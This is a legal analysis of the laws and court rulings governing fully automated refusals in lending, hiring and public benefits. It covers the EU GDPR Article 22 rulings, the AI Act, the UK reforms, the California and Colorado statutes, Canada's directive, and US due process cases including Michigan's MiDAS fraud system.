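The most important judgment on Article 22 concerns a woman called OQ in the court papers. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that sells predictions of whether people will pay their debts. SCHUFA calculates a person's score by assuming that she will behave as people with similar characteristics did. OQ asked the company to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some entries that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

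OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice answered on 7 December 2023, more than five years after the complaint.

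The Court checked the three conditions in paragraph 1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but according to its preamble a decision "may include a measure", and the Court found the concept broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was fully automated. Because the Court was assessing SCHUFA's calculation, it did not matter whether someone at the bank read the application afterwards. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant regardless of who issued the refusal.

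The Court of Justice of the EU also gave a practical reason. Under the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the bank alone had made the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information. The bank might owe it, but generally would not have it. Two companies could thus split a decision so that the applicant could get an explanation from neither.

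Scoring of this kind is therefore illegal unless one of the exceptions applies. In Germany, the most likely basis for an exception was a section of the federal data protection act that sets conditions for using credit scores. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about this section because it regulates how lenders use a score, not how an agency produces one. The Court of Justice left this question to the German judges, but held that a national law cannot authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy, or fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against a person's rights.

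The judgment closes an obvious loophole, but its reach is unclear because the Court did not define "draws strongly". It did not need to, since the Wiesbaden court had already found that low scores almost always led to refusal. The ruling might not cover a score that a lender treats as one of ten factors, and it might or might not cover one that a lender follows in 70 per cent of cases. A scoring company can't fully control whether its score counts as a decision, because that depends on how each bank uses it.

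It is also unclear what the judgment means for an office that calculates its own risk score and has a caseworker sign the result. Part of the Court's reasoning depended on the involvement of three parties, and an office that does everything itself has the information that the bank lacked. Still, under the broad reading of "decision", the office would struggle to defend itself by pointing to a caseworker who handles eighty files a day. The EDPS's recommendation to presume that such decisions are automated fits this reading. The judgment helps less with the Dutch woman whose old salary determined her case at the data-matching step. Suwinet passed on a fact about her without evaluating her, so it is doubtful that a court would call that step a decision.

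### What the company has to explain and prove

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the same court considered what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people could not use either. The judges suggested that a company might tell the applicant how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

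This kind of explanation would have been very useful to the woman with the outdated salary. If the office had told her "you would have qualified with an income below 1,200 euros" instead of "income too high", she might have asked which income it had used. Such explanations work less well for a model with hundreds of inputs, because many different changes could have reversed the refusal and the company can choose which to mention.

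Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had relied on trade secrecy. The judges held that a company can still seek to protect a secret, but it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A national law may not automatically deny applicants access whenever a trade secret is involved.

An organisation can avoid this duty if a person really made the decision, so it matters who has to prove that. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers who could no longer get work through Uber's app because the company had deactivated their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist team had examined the software's signals before anyone lost an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement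 was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications the employees had, and the employees had not spoken to the drivers.

The court based its ruling on what Uber failed to prove, so the ruling doesn't show how often the employees disagreed with the software. It also comes from one Dutch appeal court and does not bind courts elsewhere. But it suggests that a job description will not persuade a sceptical judge, so an organisation should keep records of what its reviewers looked at and how often they changed the result.

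### Where German officials must decide themselves

The rules for public offices depend largely on the national laws that authorise automation. Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, or VwVfG) has allowed fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits automation for that type of decision and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". This margin is room to judge whether someone meets a vague condition, such as suitability for the civil service.

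The reason is that German law requires an official with discretion to consider the individual case in light of the law's purpose, and failing to use that discretion at all is itself a legal error. A program cannot consider a case in this way, because it can only apply criteria that somebody chose before the person applied. This conclusion about discretion is the same as in the argument above, but German law applies it to approvals as well as refusals.

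If the law says that the office "may" stop payments to the man who missed two appointments because he was in intensive care, section 35a keeps the decision with an official. If the law says "must", the office has no discretion, and a legislature could permit software to stop the payments. The section therefore protects people where the law already lets an official help them, but does nothing for someone subject to a harsh rule without exceptions.

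Section 35a would not govern most German benefits, because the Social Code has its own procedure. Section 31a of its tenth book permits full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The office must also consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automated procedure would not have found. This rule may be better for the man in intensive care, since it depends on his situation as well as on the wording of the law. But he has to report his illness, which is difficult from a hospital bed.

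### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how organisations build and run certain AI systems. Its Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including when public authorities use AI to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also includes credit scoring and recruitment.

Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system, such as a benefits office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell applicants that it is using the system on them. Article 86 entitles a person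 to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a human made the final decision with the system's help.

None of these articles forbids automatic refusal. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and can stop the system seems to satisfy the wording of Article 14, even if nobody reads the refusal letters. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications, but it has no similar rule for benefits. Whether a supervisor watching a dashboard notices the system's mistakes is a separate, empirical question.

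The Act may also not cover many of these systems, because its preamble excludes software that only executes rules defined by people. A rule engine such as Avola would probably be excluded, so the Dutch woman would have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Annex III systems were due to comply from August 2026, but the EU adopted amendments to the AI rules on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that a draft of the amendments justified the delay on the grounds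 that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Until the duties apply, Article 22 remains the main EU protection against automatic refusal.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22, as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. The Commission's wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft for the national governments. This wording would replace the article's opening, which gives a person the right not to be subject to automated decisions, with a statement that a decision may be fully automated "only where" it meets one of the three existing exceptions.

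This change of form may matter less than it seems, because a rule that allows something in only three cases has the same effect as a prohibition with three exceptions. But removing the word "right" could weaken a person's position in court, since the Court of Justice of the EU used that word as its starting point in the SCHUFA case.

The more important change was to the contract exception. Suppose a bank wants a model to decline loan applications. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for the contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists, and a loan officer may be such a method. The Commission wanted to let the bank rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision. Under its explanatory recital, the bank should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but it would no longer have to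 compare them with a loan officer.

The governments disagreed about this. In February 2026, the Council presidency, which rotates among the member states and leads their negotiations, removed the change from its draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion. Its *Assessment of the first draft* warned that the Commission's version could make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings, and urged governments to reject any reopening of the article.

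They reopened it two months later. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, records that several governments had asked for a compromise. The presidency kept the prohibition, the right and the three exceptions, and moved the clarification about contracts to a recital. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), takes the same approach. Its recital explains that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it isn't the only way to reach the decision.

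A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding, so a judge could still ask whether automation was necessary. But lenders would cite the recital in disputes, and applicants would find it harder to argue that the bank should have used a loan officer. The compromise therefore keeps the structure that EDRi wanted to protect while giving businesses much of the practical change they would have got from the Commission.

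The governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Reports on the position from the Society for Computers & Law and The Brussels Times (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*) cover cookies, data breaches and the definition of personal data, but do not mention Article 22. The May draft is therefore a reasonable guide to what the governments want, though not proof of it. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and the old Article 22 applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

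### Britain's change of default

Britain has already gone further in allowing machines to decide alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. An organisation with safeguards in place may now let a machine make a significant decision alone on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, except a newly created ground called "recognised legitimate interests". The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

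| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A machine may not decide alone unless an exception applies | A machine may decide alone, with safeguards, unless it uses sensitive data |
| When a machine decides alone | The decision is "solely" automated | There is no "meaningful human involvement" |
| A lender's model declines a loan | The lender needs a contract that makes automation necessary, explicit consent or an authorising law | The lender needs an ordinary legal basis and the safeguards |
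| A benefits office stops a payment because of income data | The office normally needs a law that authorises automation | The office needs a legal basis for using the data, and the safeguards |
| An authority cuts care hours because of health data | The authority needs explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest | Much the same |
| What the applicant can demand | Human intervention, a chance to give her views, and a way to contest the decision | The same, and the organisation must tell her about the decision |

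The British test for human involvement is clearer than the word "solely". When organisations judge whether a person's involvement was meaningful, the Act also requires them to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling. The ICO's draft guidance applies this test fairly strictly. The manager who glances at the red candidates before rejecting them would not be meaningfully involved, so the employer would owe those candidates the safeguards. But the ICO also takes the view that a human makes the decision when a machine only applies a simple rule, which could leave some refusals by fixed rules outside the safeguards. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could loosen or tighten the test without a new Act.

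Older case law also limits British public offices. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords held that an authority with discretion may adopt a policy but must remain willing to listen to someone with something new to say. If software refuses everyone outside the policy, nobody listens to what the applicant has to say. This limit resembles section 35a, but an applicant has to go to court to enforce it, and the judges might be satisfied if the authority is willing to reconsider on request.

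### What looser rules would gain and lose

The best argument for the British approach is that a prohibition encourages organisations to pretend that people make their decisions. If a bank may not let its model decline loans, the cheapest solution is to pay someone to click through the model's refusals. The applicant waits longer for the same answer, and if the bank succeeds in presenting this as a human decision, she also loses the rights that come with an automated one. A rule that permits automation with safeguards at least lets her know what happened. British organisations still have some reason to exaggerate the human role, because the safeguards apply only when there is no meaningful human involvement, but they have less to gain from it than a company that would otherwise be breaking the law.

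Looser rules also make it easier to approve people quickly. The earlier calculation supported automatic approval in a wide range of cases, but Article 22 allows an automatic decision only under an exception, even when the decision helps the person. It is also strange to ask whether a loan officer could have made the decision when customers want an answer at ten in the evening and the officer would have followed the model anyway.

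These are good arguments for letting machines approve and for being honest about automation, but weaker ones for letting machines refuse. An exception for approvals alone, like the German one for insurers, would allow a machine to approve a loan at ten in the evening and leave any refusal for an officer to consider the next morning. The Commission and the British Parliament instead loosened the rules for both kinds of decision, accepting more automatic refusals in exchange for faster approvals.

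The contract exception is also very wide. Landlords, employers, insurers and banks all make contracts, and an applicant who needs a flat can rarely insist on a landlord who reads applications himself. If automation counts as necessary whenever a company finds it useful for its contracts, most private refusals could become automatic. The applicant would still have a right to a human reviewer, but she could use it only if she learned of the refusal, understood that a machine had made it and had the energy to complain.

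For public benefits, Britain's change has a different drawback, which is that some offices can automate refusals without outside approval. In the EU, an office normally needs a law that authorises automation, so a legislature or a government has to approve it in public and write down the safeguards. A British office that uses no sensitive data can introduce automatic refusals under its existing powers, though it must still protect the applicant's rights. The British rules are too recent to show whether offices will use this freedom to refuse more people, or mainly to pay eligible people sooner.

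## Which American and Canadian rules require a person to review a refusal?

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22. Federal law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the reasons, but it doesn't require a person at the lender to have read the application. Public agencies must also respect the constitutional right to due process, which the next section covers. Otherwise the states write their own rules, and three recent ones from California and Colorado begin to apply to companies in 2027. Canada's federal government has had a rule for its own departments since 2019.

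These rules differ mainly in when a person has to act. Canada's rule and a new California statute on dismissals require a person to be involved before the decision is made, at least in serious cases. California's privacy regulations and the Colorado statute mostly allow the refusal to be issued first and then give the refused person a way to ask for a human reviewer.

### California: a reviewer who takes the system outside the rules

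The California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, adopted regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025. Companies that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply to larger for-profit businesses, so they do not cover public benefits offices. According to PYMNTS, they cover decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare.

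A system falls under the regulations only if it replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, "substantially" replacing it means using the system's output to decide without human involvement. *Automated Decisions*, a 2026 article from The Legal 500, says that for human involvement to count, the reviewer must understand and evaluate the output, consider the relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The recruiting manager who glances at the red candidates before rejecting them has that authority but does not evaluate the output, so her employer could not rely on her review to avoid the regulations.

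A company with a qualifying reviewer doesn't have to announce the system, let people opt out of it or explain it afterwards. According to the human resources association SHRM, an earlier draft also covered scores that a human reviewer used as a primary factor in the decision. Under the final text, the rules probably don't apply to a bank whose loan officer reads every file, even if the officer follows the score 95 per cent of the time.

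This approach has some merit, because a company can avoid the paperwork by employing people who really read the applications, which is what the regulations are meant to encourage. But a company can also try to avoid it by overstating what its reviewers do, and the ICO's employers show how easily that happens. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records another change in the same direction. Companies must assess the risks of their systems, but the agency deleted language about evaluating the need for human involvement.

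If no qualifying person takes part, the company must tell people about the system in advance and normally let them opt out. It can drop the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can reverse the result. The online lender from the first section could therefore keep rejecting people within seconds if its complaints desk met the standard. The lender's position under the GDPR's contract exception is similar.

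The appeal may also be slow. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) gives a company 45 days to answer an appeal, as with other privacy requests, and allows an extension to 90. A borrower who wants to refinance a loan can perhaps wait that long, but someone who wants a particular flat will have lost it to another tenant.

A separate exception lets employers reject job applicants automatically without offering either an opt-out or a human appeal. It applies if the employer uses the system only to assess whether a person can do the job, and the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Applicants can still ask for information about the decision, but they have to know that there is something to ask about. In a comment published by EPIC, a privacy group, a coalition objected that the revised regulations no longer required a notice after an adverse decision. The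 agency made no further substantive changes, so the objection also applies to the final rules.

### Colorado: review afterwards, if the cost is reasonable

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's broad 2024 AI Act for decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq (2026), the new law moves from general governance and impact assessments to notices, correction of data and human review.

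The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers any system that "materially influences" a decision about education, work, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The system in the California example would still be covered even though the loan officer reads every file, because the score influences what she does. Colorado's law therefore covers many decision-support systems that California's rules do not.

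A company must post a general notice that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played, and to tell them how to correct their data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, training, and enough information to understand the output and its limits. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". A caseworker who has eighty files and sees only the scores would meet almost none of these requirements.

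If the woman with the outdated salary had applied in Colorado to an organisation that the statute covers, she could have corrected the figure, and the reviewer would have had to look at her payslip if she supplied it. She could have done much less about a bad prediction, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

But the company owes her a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act had required human review on appeal where it was "technically feasible", and it nearly always is. Now cost matters too, but the statute doesn't specify how much. Suppose an employer rejects 50,000 applicants a month, 5 per cent of them ask for a review, and each review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 625 hours a month, or about four full-time employees. A company of that size could surely afford them, but it might argue that four extra salaries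 are unreasonable because it automated the process to save on salaries. The attorney general has to adopt rules on the review right by 1 January 2027, which could settle some of this uncertainty.

Several exclusions limit the statute further. It does not count fraud prevention and identity checks as consequential decisions, so it may not protect a person whose bank freezes their account after a fraud alert. Insurers that comply with Colorado's separate insurance rules count as compliant, and most healthcare organisations are exempt from the main duties. (Some states have special statutes for health insurers.) The statute lists public benefits as a covered field, but its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", and it isn't obvious that a state agency is one.

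Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. A person who never received her notice can complain to him but cannot sue. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, which is very little for overseeing every lender, landlord and employer in the state. It assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

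### California: dismissals need corroboration

California's Senate Bill 947 is narrower and much stricter about timing. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 and signed this one, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It applies to private and public employers from 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying "solely" on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer "primarily relies" on the system, it must have a person corroborate the result. The employer may not use the result if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. This review is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, and the employee doesn't have to request it.

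How much this review requirement prevents depends on what "corroborate" means. Suppose a warehouse system flags a packer for 40 idle periods because his scanner was broken. His supervisor opens the scanner log, sees 40 gaps and confirms the result. The statute seems to allow this, because she may use the same data that produced the output. She may also look at other material, such as his earlier evaluations, but she doesn't have to ask him what happened. An earlier version of the bill would have required an independent investigation, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. That would have been more likely to reveal the broken scanner.

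The harder problem is that the statute does not define "primarily". Suppose a system lists the ten lowest-scoring employees in a department and a manager chooses three of them to dismiss. She may know all ten well and have good reasons for her choice. The employer will say that it relied on her judgement, and the three employees will answer that nobody outside the list was at risk. If the employees are right, the employer owes them corroboration, notice and a description of their data; otherwise it owes them none of these. The National Law Review expects litigation over the missing definition.

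The burden of proof helps employees here. Once someone shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer that kept no records of what its managers considered will have trouble proving either, as Uber found in Amsterdam. But someone first has to find out that the employer used a system. The employer has to send its notice only if it primarily relied on one, and it makes that judgement itself. If it judges wrongly or dishonestly, the employee receives an ordinary dismissal letter.

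The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate and issue citations, and public prosecutors can sue. The penalty is $500 per violation, which is less than many workers earn in a week but becomes substantial when an employer dismisses a thousand people by the same method. A critical commentary in The National Law Review points out that employees can't sue under the Act for lost wages or distress. A California statute for labour violations may let them sue for the penalties on the state's behalf. The commentary also says the Act doesn't cover gig workers, which would exclude people in the position of the Uber drivers. A union can waive the Act in a collective agreement if the agreement gives other protection from algorithmic management.

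### Who answers for a rejected job application

SB 947 protects people who already have a job, so applicants rejected by a system must rely on other laws. The most important American case on such rejections rests on old discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a company that supplies recruitment systems to employers, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

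Workday argued that it only supplied tools and that its customers chose whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the traditional job of screening out candidates. Mobley alleged that the software did more than apply the employers' criteria, because it recommended some people and rejected others. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned.

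The two Workday rulings establish that a supplier can't escape a lawsuit merely because another company's name is on the rejection letter. The SCHUFA judgment reached a similar result from a different starting point, since it also looked at who in effect made the decision. The employers remain liable for their own hiring too. Neither Workday ruling found that the software discriminates, or that it rejected Mobley without a person being involved. In discrimination cases under state law, Colorado's statute now requires a court to allocate fault between the developer and the organisation that used the system, and it voids any contract clause that shifts the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other.

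Discrimination law is a poor substitute for a reviewer, though. Mobley can win damages years later if he proves that the software disadvantaged older applicants as a group. The law does not help him if the software rejected him after misreading a date on his CV, as long as it made such mistakes equally often for everyone.

### Canada: a human decides when the impact is high

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for how federal departments run, issues the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive applies when a department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision about someone, such as whether to grant them a benefit or a permit. It covers software that applies fixed rules as well as learned models, so it would cover a system like Avola if a Canadian federal department used one.

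Before using a system, the department fills in a long questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score, and the score puts the system at one of four levels:

- Level I: little or no impact, easily reversible and brief
- Level II: moderate impact, likely to be reversible and short-term
- Level III: high impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing
- Level IV: very high impact, irreversible and perpetual

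At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At level III and above, people must take part at defined points in the process, and a human must make the final decision, whether it is an approval or a refusal. At every level, the directive requires the department to tell people how they can challenge a decision.

Of the rules in this section, this one is closest to the earlier calculation, because it requires human review where a mistake would do the most harm. However, it assigns the level to the system, while the harm depends on the applicant. For most people, losing a modest payment for a month is short-term and reversible. For a man two weeks behind on his rent, it may lead to eviction, and a level II system could stop his payment without human review.

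The scoring can also remove the requirement for a human decision because a department has taken precautions such as careful testing, which makes errors less likely but doesn't give anyone a hearing. Levels III and IV begin above 50 and 75 per cent of the maximum impact score. A department that has taken enough precautions, which include consulting experts and testing its data, has its score reduced by 15 per cent. A system at 58 per cent would then drop below 50, from level III to level II, and would no longer require a human decision.

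Departments score their own systems, although they have to publish the results. The directive is an internal government policy, not a statute, so an applicant would normally have to challenge the refusal itself, through the benefit's appeal process or in the Federal Court, and cite the department's breach of the directive as part of her argument.

The directive doesn't apply to companies or provincial offices. Quebec's law for businesses, in force since September 2023, resembles Article 22 but doesn't prohibit fully automated decisions. A company that makes a decision exclusively by automated means must tell the person so by the time it announces the decision, and must let the person present her case to an employee who can review the decision.

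### The federal challenge to the state laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force for litigation over state AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 Act. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado, claiming that the Act violated its freedom of speech, and the Department of Justice joined the case.

On 27 April the court entered an order that both sides had agreed to. The Legal 500 reports that the order bars the attorney general from starting to investigate or otherwise enforce the original Act or its replacement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. That request is due within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules, and the state scheduled a public hearing on them for 26 October 2026. If Colorado adopts the rules on the deadline of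 1 January 2027, the request could come as late as 29 January, and the court would then need time to decide.

The order leaves the statute valid, but it exempts violations based on when they happen. If a landlord refuses a tenant in January 2027 and ignores her request for a human review, the attorney general could not pursue the violation then or in the summer, and nobody else can enforce the new duties. Compliance in Colorado will therefore be close to voluntary for the first weeks or months.

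The executive order's substantive objection was that Colorado might force AI models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. That objection was relevant to the 2024 Act, which required companies to take care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", but it has little force against the replacement, which dropped that framework. Sending a letter that explains a refusal doesn't change the model's output, and neither does having a person check that output against a payslip. xAI's free speech argument could still apply in a weaker form, because the replacement also requires companies to make certain statements to their customers.

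The practical argument, that state laws form a patchwork, is better. Colorado's statute covers a bank whose loan officers read every file, but California's regulations do not. An employer in both states has to work out whether its software replaces its managers, materially influences them or is what they primarily rely on. A single national rule would be simpler for companies and easier for applicants to understand.

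Defenders of the state laws can answer that there is no such national rule. States have regulated lending, housing and employment for generations, and an executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute. That requires an act of Congress, a federal regulation based on one, or a court ruling that the statute is unconstitutional. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. The Federal Trade Commission has argued in a proposed policy statement that some state restrictions on the accuracy of AI output may conflict with federal consumer law, but it had not adopted the statement by mid-October 2026. Unless Congress passes a national standard that includes some form of review, a federal victory would simplify the rules mainly by reducing protections for refused applicants.

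### The rules side by side

| Rule | Covered decisions | When a person must review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations (compliance from 1 January 2027) | Larger businesses' decisions on finance, housing, education, work and healthcare, if no qualifying human takes part | After the refusal, if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out; hiring has a separate exception | Opt-out or appeal; enforcement by the agency or the attorney general |
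| California SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Before the decision, if the employer primarily relies on a system | $500 penalty per violation; action by the Labor Commissioner or prosecutors; no personal claim for lost wages |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Decisions on education, work, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare and essential government services that a system materially influences, with wide exemptions | After the refusal, on request, to the extent commercially reasonable | Explanation within 30 days and correction of data; enforcement by the attorney general only, currently on hold |
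| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (since 2019) | Federal departments' administrative decisions | Before the decision at levels III and IV; no general requirement at levels I and II | The usual appeals and judicial review |
| Quebec's private-sector privacy law (since September 2023) | Businesses' decisions based exclusively on automated processing | After the decision, when the person puts her case to an employee | Notice, reasons on request and a chance to be heard; enforcement by the privacy regulator |

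## What did American courts find when benefit systems refused people automatically?

American benefits offices must follow the Constitution as well as statutes. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fifth Amendment applies the same rule to the federal government. Private lenders and landlords don't have to provide due process, so this protection covers roughly the offices that California's privacy regulations, and perhaps Colorado's statute, do not. A benefit counts as the property of someone already receiving it if, by statute, everyone who meets certain conditions is entitled to it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether first-time applicants have the same protection, though many lower courts think they do.

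### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way the city ended their welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was eligible discussed it with her and then asked a supervisor to agree. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could include a written statement. She could get a proper hearing only after the payments had stopped.

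The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to take place before the city stopped benefits, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while she waited. The hearing could be less formal than a trial, but the city had to tell her its reasons in time to respond, let her speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against her, and give her an impartial decision-maker who relied only on the law and the evidence at the hearing. A written statement was not enough, since many recipients could not write well enough to make their case.

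Officials had looked at every file, so none of those refusals was automatic, but the procedure was still unconstitutional because the recipients had no chance to answer. That chance is also central to the ethical argument for a hearing. The Court left open whether someone needs an oral hearing when nobody disputes the facts, as with the man of 40 who applies for a pension.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court refused to extend the same right to George Eldridge, whose disability benefits had ended. It set out three factors that courts still weigh:

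- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits did not depend on being poor, so the Court assumed he was less likely to be desperate than a welfare recipient. His case rested mainly on medical reports, which an official can judge on paper more easily than a witness's honesty. Hearings for everyone in his position would have been expensive. He could have a hearing later and back pay if he won, although the process typically took more than a year.

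The weight of the first factor in an automatic refusal depends on the benefit. Food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, are much closer to Goldberg's welfare payments than to Eldridge's benefits. To illustrate the other two factors, suppose an office pays $30 to have someone check each termination its software proposes, and the checker catches half of the wrong ones. The office spends $600 for each wrong termination it prevents if 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong, and $6,000 if 1 per cent are. Courts don't calculate like this, but an agency that has never measured its error rate will struggle to argue that checking is a waste of money.

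The test gives weak protection to people with unusual circumstances because the Court said that it judges a procedure by how it works in most cases, not in rare exceptions. A system that is almost always right could therefore pass even if it stops the payments of the man in intensive care.

Agencies can also reply that a later appeal corrects any mistake, and *Mathews* gives them some support. But before Eldridge's payments stopped, officials had read his doctors' reports, told him their provisional conclusion and the reasons for it, and considered his written answer. An office that stops a payment overnight and explains why afterwards offers much less protection. This argument is fairly strong if the benefit does not depend on need and the recipient has seen the data and had a real chance to correct it, even if software made the first decision. It is weak if the recipient lives on the benefit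 or never learns why it ended.

### How software weakens both protections

The legal scholar Danielle Citron gave the first full account of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Many systems keep no record of which facts and rules produced a result, so the agency can't explain in its notice why a recipient's benefit ended. Automation bias also weakens hearings, because it can affect the official who should correct the computer's mistakes.

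Citron also noticed that programmers make law by accident. When they turn statutes into code, they may narrow or change a rule without a vote or an opportunity for public comment. She reported that programmers had embedded more than 900 incorrect rules in Colorado's benefits system. The law traditionally separates rulemaking, which needs public participation, from individual decisions, which need notice and a hearing. Faulty code changes rules and decides individual cases at the same time, and can do so without the safeguards required for either.

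She recommended that systems keep an audit trail, and that hearing officers learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they rely on a computer's finding. Agencies should test their software, publish its rules, and not automate decisions that need discretion. She also thought courts applying *Mathews* should remember that a fault in code affects many people. Paying an expert to examine a program may seem extravagant for one person's appeal but quite cheap if the program has refused thousands of people.

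### Michigan: fraud by questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for discrepancies in claimants' records. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system then flagged the claimant, generated questionnaires, and reached a finding through logic trees, which are fixed sequences of branching questions. According to Justia's summary of the appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), not returning the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, as did choosing certain multiple-choice answers.

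This was a poor way to establish fraud, which normally requires a deliberate lie. The software treated people who had moved, or who had found a job and stopped reading the agency's messages, the same as people with something to hide.

According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), benefits stopped immediately and MiDAS automatically imposed severe fines, even on claimants who had never received any benefits. Most claimants found out only after the time to appeal had run out, so the right to appeal did not protect them. The Michigan agency then took money from their wages and tax refunds.

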